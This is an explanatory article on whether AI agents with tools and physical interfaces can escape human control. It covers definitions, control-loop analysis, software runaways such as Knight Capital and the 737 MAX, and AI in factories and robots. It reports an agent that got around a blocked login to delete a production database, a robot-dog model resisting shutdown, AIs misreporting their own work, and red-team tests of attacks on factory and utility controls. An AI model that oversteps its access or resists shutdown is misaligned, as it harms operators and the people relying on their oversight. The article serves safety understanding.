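# Could AI systems with tools, sensors and physical interfaces run beyond human control?

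## What would count as an AI system running beyond human control?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the field's early days, and governments have recently taken it up. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 counts it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of advanced models must identify and report, and that a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess the risk. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, spoke of future AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control", as quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate.

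The phrase has no agreed definition, though. Stix and her co-authors at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research looked for one in the AI literature and did not find it. Other industries' uses of the term did not help, because in car safety it can mean a skid, and in the nuclear industry it can mean a chain reaction that ends in an explosion or a radioactive source that has gone missing. Two people arguing about AI will make little progress if one pictures a deleted file and the other pictures human extinction.

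### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, but it cannot open a file or send a message. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) contrasts a chatbot, which waits for a question, with an agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools available to it.

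An AI agent runs in a loop. The surrounding software sends the model a goal and a list of tools, which are any programs, accounts or services the agent can call, such as a browser, a code runner or a payment system. The model replies with text that names a tool and the action to take with it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the software reaches a limit and stops it. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the software may also save notes to a file and load them later as the agent's memory. An agent can also hand parts of its task to sub-agents, which are additional running models with their own instructions and sometimes their own passwords.

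The model can act on the world only through software that people can change, so they can intervene there. But this arrangement can also make a task harder to stop, because the work can spread. By the time an operator presses stop, the task may be running in four sub-agents and a queue of scheduled jobs, and closing the original session may not end any of them. The UN panel therefore holds that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and not the model alone.

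An agent's authorised scope is the actions, systems and data that the responsible people have allowed for a task. Its permission is everything that its login makes technically possible, which may be more. Suppose a firm asks an agent to sort the March invoices and gives it a login that could also delete the entire archive. Deleting the archive would be outside the agent's authorised scope, but the agent could do it without breaking into anything.

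Some agents are also connected to physical equipment. A sensor, such as a thermometer or camera, measures the state of the world, and an actuator, such as a motor, valve or lock, changes that state. An embedded interface lets software read or command a machine, vehicle, building or plant. With a sensor and an actuator, an agent can run a control loop, in which it observes a process, decides what to do, acts and observes the result. Mistakes become harder to undo, because restoring a backup can repair a database but not a chemical spill. The agent also depends on readings it may be unable to check, so a stuck thermometer can lead it to issue a dangerous command even when its reasoning is sound. In mid-2026, the UN panel still listed interaction with physical systems among AI's weaknesses.

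### Four accounts of losing control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers control lost when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This definition comes from the panel's September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, and is quoted here from its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

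The word "reliably" matters because people may stop a system once and still lack control of it, if they were lucky or the system was weak. The panel applies this reasoning to the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. People halted those agents, but the panel does not take that as assurance that people can halt more capable ones. The meaning of "or" is less clear. In ordinary English, someone who "cannot read or write" can do neither, and on that reading a system that ignores instructions but has a working off switch remains under control. If any one failure were enough, every chatbot that sometimes ignores an instruction would count as running beyond human control.

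Thirty governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit in Britain. Its 2025 edition, as summarised by the House of Lords Library, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. Passive loss of control happens when people stop exercising proper oversight because the system's decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes them to automate more than they can supervise. Active loss of control happens when the system itself undermines control. Someone may have designed it to do so, perhaps to cause harm or to protect it from interference, or the behaviour may arise unintentionally.

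The terms "passive" and "active" describe how control is lost and do not indicate how bad the result is. Stix and colleagues point out that the report's definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the European code of practice does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. The two documents both draw on wide expert consultation, but they disagree about whether a system that people later bring back under control was ever out of control.

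Stix and colleagues respond by grading the outcomes. They gathered scenarios from the literature and plotted 12 of them on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly; persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They then drew three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. The damage stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use to mark an event of national significance.
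- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the example.

Taken literally, the top degree, strict loss of control, would leave no survivors to identify it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases it as high severity combined with high persistence, which includes disasters that people survive but cannot end. In this more useful sense, strict loss of control is serious harm that nobody can practically end. Stix and colleagues' plot uses economic impact as a rough proxy for both severity and persistence, on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, and they warn that the boundaries are not exact. They also have no name for a mild problem that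 nobody can get rid of.

None of this tells an operator at a screen whether control has failed today. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, offers a test for that purpose. Accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope, within the time that the task allows. The time has to cover the whole response:

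time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver the order + time to confirm its effect < time until unacceptable harm

Suppose an open valve will flood a control room in four minutes, and the operator needs one minute to notice, two to decide and two to get the command through. The operator is formally in charge but needs five minutes, which is too long to prevent the flood. The total should also include the time needed to confirm that the command worked, because if it fails unnoticed, the time for a second attempt is lost.

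The test separates three findings. If there is evidence that a system exceeded its authority, the finding is a boundary violation. If there is evidence that people could not contain the activity in time, it is a failure of operational control. If the evidence is missing or unreliable, control is unverified, and the organisation should have to justify letting the system keep its permissions. The test comes from an opinion piece, which has far less standing than a UN panel, but engineers can apply it using timed measurements.

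### Error, misuse, misalignment and consciousness

Human control over an AI system is in question only when people cannot halt or contain the consequences of what it does. People routinely correct a system's wrong answers and actions, but an error can also lead to consequences they cannot stop. Stix and colleagues name two possible triggers for loss of control, misalignment and what they call pure malfunctions, and argue that malfunctions would still occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment completely.

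Misuse is nearly the opposite of loss of control, because the harm comes from someone who does control the system, such as a criminal who orders an agent to rob a bank. The two overlap when somebody deliberately builds or releases a system that nobody, including its maker, can bring back under control.

None of the four accounts requires a system to be conscious, or to feel, want or resent anything, and the operational test explicitly requires no proof that the machine meant to defy anyone. A heater with a jammed switch will overheat a house even though it has no desires. McCallum made a similar point when he remarked that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" and that ignoring its potential to cause harm would still be reckless.

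Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends it to pursue, and misaligned if it pursues others. They argue that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. It is sufficient because developers intend, among other things, that the system should stop when they tell it to, so a system that robustly pursues their intentions will stop. It is not necessary because people can also control a misaligned system by running it on a machine without a network connection, giving it few permissions, and having a second program check each action before it takes effect.

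Alignment is not always sufficient. It affects how a system responds to the orders it receives, so even a perfectly aligned agent will keep working if a stop command never arrives. Developers can also intend harm, and aligning a system with them does not protect anyone else.

Uuk and colleagues, drawing on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, add that explicit control, in which a system follows orders literally, is unsafe. An order to free up disk space, for example, would justify wiping the disk. Some orders, such as "disobey me", are also impossible to follow literally. Developers can instead let a system apply common sense to a command, model what the person probably wanted, or act without commands on its predictions of what people would approve. Each step away from literal obedience protects against bad orders but makes the system harder to predict. Uuk and colleagues count control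 as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This is a lower bar than the UN panel's, because a system that developers cannot predict may still have an off switch.

### Three cases

Suppose an agent deletes a file after its user told it not to, and the user notices, ends the session and restores the file from a backup. This is a deviation, near the bottom of the three-degree scale, and a boundary violation under the operational test. It does not meet the UN panel's threshold if the user can rely on the stop working. It would count as loss of control under a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose definition, as Stix and colleagues quote it, includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". That definition also covers everyday software failures. If the file was instead a hospital's only record of a patient's allergies, with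 no backup, the stop came too late to prevent the deletion, and operational control failed even though the agent halted at once.

Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical logistics agent whose operator discovers unreliable data and suspends the agent's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service, past the deadline for safe cancellation. Operational control has failed, and this is a runaway system because its consequential actions continue while the responsible people are trying to stop them and cannot do so in time. The severity depends on the cargo. Sending office chairs to the wrong depot would be a deviation, while leaving a region without insulin for a week, until somebody finds the service and revokes its access, would be a bounded loss of control. The case falls short of strict loss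 because people can still find the service and shut it down. It also fits poorly into the passive and active forms, since the operator was watching and acted, and the agents need not have resisted. Both agents could be aligned, and the stop order might simply never have been passed on.

Suppose copies of a system are running on servers that nobody can locate. People cannot direct, constrain or stop them, so they meet the UN panel's threshold on either reading of "or". If the system made the copies itself to escape oversight, this is active loss of control, with no clear way to regain it. The case is harder to place on the three-degree scale. If the copies keep disabling hospital networks while every search for them fails, that is strict loss of control. If they sit idle or send a little spam, they are highly persistent but barely severe, a combination that Stix and colleagues did not name.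 It would be odd to call this a deviation, because people can easily contain a deviation. The strict label would assume harm that has not happened, although nobody could rule out future harm without access to the copies.

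## How do automated systems run away even when they have no goals of their own?

Some of the best-documented failures of control involve ordinary software that only followed fixed rules, such as a flight-control program in 2018, a share-trading program in 2012 and a selling algorithm in 2010. Investigators reconstructed parts of these events second by second, so it is possible to see where control failed.

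### Where a control loop breaks

For example, a person or a program may control a pump that fills a water tank. This controller reads the water level from a float, compares it with a rule such as "stop at 90 per cent" and sends a command to the pump's switch. The level changes, the float registers the change, and the cycle repeats. The controller also needs some model of the tank, including its size and how fast the pump fills it. Safety engineers call this the process model.

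The tank can overflow in several ways. If the float sticks at 60 per cent, the controller will keep the pump running, as its rule requires. If someone fits a faster pump and nobody updates the process model, the stop command will go out too late. A command sent on time may also get lost or reach a jammed switch. If two controllers share the pump, one keeping the tank full for firefighters and the other keeping it low for repairs, each may undo the other's commands while doing its own job correctly.

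A search for broken parts would find the stuck float and the jammed switch but miss the rest. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) instead treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any component has failed. Its companion procedure, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, identify how each command could be unsafe, and work out what might cause that. A command can be unsafe if it is not given when needed, is given when it does harm, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or stops too soon.

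Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied the method to AI. They treated a human operator as the controller and an AI system as part of the process the operator controls. The operator's commands include new instructions, extra software safeguards and, in an emergency, a shutdown. The researchers then listed what could go wrong at each point in the control loop because the process contains an AI.

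Much of their list concerns the operator. Operators who underestimate a system will give it safeguards suited to a weaker one, while those who overestimate it will rely on it for work it cannot do. If the system acts faster than the operator can react, the operator has to predict what it will do, and will probably predict badly. Operators may also realize they should shut a system down but keep it running because their business depends on it.

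Other entries concern the AI system. It may report inaccurately on its own work, which corrupts the feedback, or fail to carry out a command because it is pursuing some other objective. An AI pursuing its own goals might also manipulate the check that confirms a command's origin, so that the real operator appears to be an impostor. Less expectedly, a well-aligned system might disobey a command because it worked out that obeying would make the process dangerous, in which case the operator would lose control even though the system was doing what its designers wanted.

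Barrett and colleagues tried out the list on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. The dangerous state is a threat that nobody has identified. If plotters change their code words and the agency takes weeks to approve an update, the right command arrives too late. If staff take a faulty agent out of service and put it back before it is safe, the command to keep it out of service ends too soon.

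The exercise shows that STPA can organise worries about AI, but it provides no evidence of how often these failures happen. Barrett and colleagues did not compare STPA with rival methods, and they accept that no hazard analysis is certain to find every danger. They also studied only the simplest loop and left out interactions between several agents or controllers. This is a large omission because conflict between controllers was central to one of the worst software-related accidents of recent years.

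### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had a new program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the plane's angle to the oncoming air became too steep during manual flight with the flaps up. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS depended too heavily on a single sensor to measure that angle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Mechanics had replaced the left sensor the day before the flight. The new sensor's readings were off by 21 degrees, and the test after installation did not reveal the error.

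Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain used an electric control to bring it back up, and about five seconds after he let go, MCAS pushed it down again. The flight recorder logged more than 20 activations in six and a half minutes, and the captain corrected nearly all of them. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were mostly shorter. About a minute later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

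The pilots could have stopped the program with a cockpit switch that cut off the motor moving the tail. The evening before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, used that switch and landed safely. They reported some of the faults afterwards but did not mention the switch. Boeing had not described MCAS in the flight manual or the pilots' training, so the second crew's process model did not include a program that kept moving the tail. The first officer spent much of the flight finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. In the previous section's terms, operational control had failed even though the off switch worked.

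A similar malfunction brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia in March 2019 and killed 157 people. Boeing then changed MCAS so that it acts only if two sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. The last two changes limit the software's ability to overpower the pilots, because a better sensor alone would have made conflicts between them rarer but not impossible.

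### Knight Capital and the price of delay

The stockbroking firm Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012, SMARS began to flood the market with orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, traces the fault back nine years. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

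In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight SMARS servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, they activated the old function, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

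In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were complete, but nothing passed that information to SMARS.

Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect from the market, so technicians looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

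The cost of this kind of delay follows a simple formula:

harm before a stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act) + effects already under way

When Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. These unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, or about $148 million for every minute of trading. Stopping SMARS did not remove them, and Knight ultimately lost over $460 million on them.

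Each minute of delay cost Knight about $10 million on average. At that rate, it would have lost about $50 million if it had disconnected after five minutes. The actual rate varied because the attempted repair made the problem worse, and when the rate rises, later minutes of delay cost more than earlier ones.

The formula also shows how the time was spent. Staff saw the symptoms when the market opened, so they detected the problem fairly quickly. They spent the rest of the 45 minutes looking for the cause, although they could have disconnected SMARS without finding it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected. At the average rate, the account would have passed that limit in about a second. But the limit was not linked to the software that sent the orders, so it could not work as an interlock, a safeguard that blocks a dangerous action regardless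 of what the main controller commands.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down by more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then rebounded. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, investigated the fall in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A trader had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm's rule was to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

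The rule was flawed because high volume does not always mean that many people want to buy. If five traders pass the same contract among themselves, each sale adds to the volume. High-speed trading firms were doing something close to this, and at one point they passed about 27,000 contracts among themselves in 15 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 9 per cent of volume, that activity alone would have required the algorithm to sell about 2,400 more contracts. The algorithm's own sales contributed to this trading, and the higher volume made it sell faster.

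At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price stabilised. The pause had interrupted the interaction between the selling algorithm and other traders, but it had not changed the algorithm, which kept selling until 2:51, by which time prices were rising.

Regulators gave the pause some of the credit for the recovery, though the timing alone does not prove that it was the cause. In their slides, SEC and CFTC staff (2010) date the rebound from the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later agreed the pause had worked well, but thought five seconds might be too short after a major news event. The pause covered only one market. Individual shares had their own shortage of buyers at about 2:45, and regulators soon introduced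 trial pauses for them too.

The exchange was able to act without anyone first working out what was wrong. Knight's technicians were trying to find the problem while the firm lost about $10 million a minute.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's main database and all the backups stored with it. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. "It took 9 seconds", Crane wrote, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours.

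Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task when a login problem blocked it. The agent searched local files for another way in, found an access token (a string of characters that works like a password) and used it to send the deletion request. Railway's system did not require confirmation.

Some of this evidence is weak. Crane was a customer with a grievance against both Cursor and Railway. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some details come from the agent's own account. Crane calls that account a written confession, but a model produces such text in reply to a question, and it may not describe what led to the deletion. Some early reports described the data loss as permanent, but The Verge reports that the company eventually recovered the data.

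If the outline is right, a person would have had only nine seconds after the request went out to notice it, understand it and cancel it, and nothing suggests that cancelling was possible. Someone watching might have stopped the agent earlier, while it was searching for another login. The deletion was not a runaway in the strict sense, because it was over before anyone could try to stop it. Since people recovered the data, it was probably a deviation on the three-degree scale, though a costly one for a small company. Railway later added a delay to deletions, which gives a person time to respond.

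### What changes when the software has learned its behaviour

MCAS and Power Peg did surprising things, but engineers could read the code afterwards and see why. Developers train a language model on examples and feedback, and no line of code specifies what it will do when a login fails. Barrett and colleagues note that traditional hazard analysis has worked best on systems that behave predictably, do not learn and have explicitly programmed objectives. AI systems can fail to meet any of these conditions. Operators can test an agent in many situations, but their process model will still have gaps, and they may not know where.

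An agent can also look for another route when something blocks the first one. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, the cut-out switch ended the problem because MCAS had no other way to move the tail. When the PocketOS agent was blocked, according to Particle, it looked for a different login. People want agents to look for alternatives, because one that gives up at the first error message is of little use for long tasks. But an agent that does this can get around a safeguard as easily as a fault, even without any aim of escaping control. Whether an agent might treat a stop command as another obstacle is a separate and disputed question.

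It may therefore not be enough for the operator to block one action or cancel one password. Someone has to know every other route the agent's permissions leave open. At PocketOS, those routes included a token that, according to The Verge, the company had not realised could delete its data.

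## How much of the physical world can AI agents sense and command today?

The access token that the PocketOS agent found let it control a database, and a login to a water company's control system could let an agent control pumps and valves. In late 2026, general-purpose AI models used with such equipment mostly gave advice, while people and simpler software issued the commands. Researchers had let these models steer robots and, in one laboratory, operate factory equipment with a person approving each risky step. On public roads, AI built specifically for driving directly controlled taxis.

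### Power, water and factories

Engineers call the computers that run physical equipment operational technology (OT). The term covers factory and utility controls as well as building management, fire control and door access systems. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that read sensors, apply fixed rules and switch motors or valves, do much of the work. A PLC could serve as the water tank controller described earlier.

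In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries describe where AI fits into this equipment. They use the Purdue Model, a standard scheme that sorts a plant's computers by their distance from the machinery.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
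|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Readings supply training data for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Some run small models that detect faults or balance loads |
| 2 | Operators' screens and supervisory software | Predictive models warn of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and records | Models forecast maintenance needs and make recommendations to operators |
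| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents help with workflows and data analysis |

Language models typically sit at the top layer, furthest from the machinery, and sometimes work on data copied out of the control network. The models closer to the machinery are mostly narrow ones that predict a number or flag an odd reading. Some power-sector suppliers, for example, build in models that predict how the grid's frequency will move. The agencies also describe an imaginary company that wants a model to give it 30 days' warning of generator failures. If the model is wrong, the company may replace a part too early, but the model cannot switch off the generator.

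The table mixes established uses with potential ones, and it does not show how many plants do not follow the pattern. The agencies expected suppliers to sell more devices with AI that can change how equipment is controlled. By May 2026, CISA (2026) described agents as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments".

Suppose a model at a waterworks calculates that a pump should slow down. It could tell the operator, or prepare the change and wait for approval. In both cases, a person would decide whether to change the speed. If the model could send the new speed directly to the pump's programmable logic controller (PLC), the only remaining check might be the PLC's own rules. A PLC with a fixed minimum speed would reject a dangerously low one, regardless of the model's reasoning.

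Language models are poorly suited to that last arrangement. A control loop often needs a response within a fixed time, and the agencies warn that AI may respond too late. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same reading may produce different commands. Because these models sometimes make up facts, the agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

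### Robots

Advanced robots also divide the work between two models. A language model plans what to do, such as which room to enter, and a second model turns camera images and instructions into movement. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested the planning part separately. The best language models scored 40 per cent on practical tasks on which people averaged 95 per cent. The models had most trouble planning several movements in a row and understanding social situations. Models with extra training in reasoning about physical surroundings did no better.

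That result dates from October 2025, and two experiments at the AI developer Anthropic suggest that such results can go out of date quickly. In August 2025 the company split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and had them program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to the company's model Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1, the model available at the time, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

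Ten months later a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked through most of the same tasks by itself, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, and approved commands and each move to the next task. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes three trials. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without Claude.

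The model still could not fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it could not control the ball's path well enough. Guiding a rolling ball requires watching each push and correcting the next one, whereas a model can connect to a camera by writing a working program. People could guide the ball with a handheld controller after some practice, but neither team of volunteers managed to write a program that did it. A more experienced roboticist at Anthropic did, and Ilie and colleagues think current models probably could with more time and better supporting software.

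The 19-fold speed advantage over the faster team is therefore an advantage over beginners, mostly at programming. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The model did not have to work out how to drive the robot's legs, because the robot was an off-the-shelf machine and the tasks did not include that level of control. The newer experiment does not show that the 55-percentage-point gap in Butter-Bench has closed, because the two measured different things.

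Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a demonstration in which a language model steered a robot dog on patrol around a room and could see through its camera. When the model saw a person press a shutdown button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. The demonstration shows that this behaviour can occur on a real machine, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. The button shut the robot down only at its next action, a delay that could be avoided with a switch that cut power directly to the motors.

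### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, was running hundreds of driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025. Its software, the Waymo Driver, controls the steering and brakes directly. In an unusual situation, it can send the company's remote staff a request to confirm its planned action.

On 20 December a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city (Hoodline, 2025), and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would occasionally ask for confirmation first, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The company had introduced these checks when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived at once that they backed up. Cars stood at junctions with their hazard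 lights flashing while other drivers tried to get around them. At least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025).

A hypothetical example shows why the checks failed at this scale. Suppose ten people can each answer one request a minute. If 300 requests are spread over a day, hardly any car has to wait, but if they all arrive in the same minute, the last car waits half an hour, even though every car and staff member is doing exactly what the company planned.

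Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day. It also acknowledges that delayed responses contributed to congestion. The figure counts only successes, so it doesn't show how often a car got stuck.

A little after 7 p.m., a spokesperson announced that Waymo had suspended the service, according to Mission Local (2025). The company directed its cars to pull over and park, and they were back on the road by Sunday afternoon. People could still direct and stop the fleet, so this was not a runaway. It was probably a deviation on the three-degree scale. The weakness was in the safe state, the condition engineers choose for a stopped system so that stopping does no further harm. One car waiting at a junction is usually a nuisance, but the whole fleet ran on similar software and met the same conditions,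 so many cars stopped at once and blocked the streets. They needed a second safe state, parked out of the way, and the company had to order them into it.

Waymo then updated its software to give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed "more decisively". Fewer requests should shorten the queues, but people will also check fewer of the software's decisions.

### From a login to a machine

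Most documented failures of AI agents have happened inside computer systems, largely because that is where people have deployed the agents. An agent can run code or operate an online account with text alone, but industrial plants are harder to reach. Many keep their control networks separate from their office networks and use old equipment and proprietary communication formats. Digital failures are also easier to document because software tends to record what an agent did.

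This separation often has gaps, and a password may be enough to get through one. In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published a test in which it directed AI models to attack a mock factory in an isolated laboratory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight objectives, including taking over and moving a robotic arm. In one run, a model went from the network's outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models mostly used the equipment's own commands and unchanged default passwords. One supervisory system already had logged-in connections to 14 devices, so access to that system provided a route to all of them.

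Some defences worked. In one run, a setting on the equipment blocked a remote command to start a motor, much as an interlock would. Firewalls and divisions within the network slowed the models down, but they often found another way, as the PocketOS agent did when its login failed.

Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out several limits to this evidence. People approved every break-in and every action that could have had a physical effect. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment and did not name the models, and the results need independent replication. Because the firm had told the models to attack, the test also provides little evidence of whether an agent doing ordinary work would try to reach a machine that nobody had mentioned to it.

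In another study, the security company Frenos tested ten models and found that the three best commercial ones produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90 per cent of attempts. But Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the model did not have. Frenos stressed that it had not shown that AI could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction.

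AI agents could also reach a plant's controllers through its suppliers, many of which maintain them remotely. In August 2026 US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into a widely used family of PLCs made by Siemens. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, the agencies added that owners who rely on outside contractors may not realise their controllers are exposed. If a contractor let an agent use the contractor's login, the agent could access a plant whose owner had never decided to use AI. Small utilities are badly placed to notice this. John Watters, a security executive quoted in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, describes a water utility where one IT worker looks after everything from e-mail to the PLCs.

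An agent can also affect machinery it is not connected to by giving people instructions. For example, if it mistakenly tells a technician to close a valve, a technician who trusts it will do so. This route is slower and gives the technician a chance to object, but technicians are less likely to catch a bad instruction if they have come to rely on the AI and lost the skill to spot one. CISA and its partners also raise this danger.

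There is less evidence of actual physical harm. The security firm Dragos reported in May 2026 that an attacker had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of Mexican government organisations and identify a possible route into a water system. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls. Help Net Security reports that in the six months to October 2026 attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI.

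On 30 November CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against government bodies and critical infrastructure. It did not say how many, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA judged that these tools make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change the methods or the weaknesses they exploit. The alert concerns misuse and is not evidence that agents have escaped anyone's control, but an agent acting outside its authorised scope could exploit the same weaknesses.

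### What the security agencies advise

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend that plants send data out to AI systems without giving those systems a permanent connection back in. An AI that receives only copies of the readings can be wrong about a plant but cannot directly operate it. Where AI does control equipment, the agencies want a person involved in its decisions. They also want operators to set limits on the AI's performance and return to conventional automation or manual control when it exceeds those limits.

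Manual control helps only if someone still knows how to run the plant by hand. The agencies recommend that staff keep up their manual skills and practise checking the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses. They also advise owners to list every AI component, log each one's actions under its own identity, and negotiate with suppliers to be able to turn AI features off.

Human approval is the hardest of these measures to rely on. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. An approval step prevents this only if the equipment waits for an answer, and in San Francisco the waiting caused trouble. The guidance is also voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that existing international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing.

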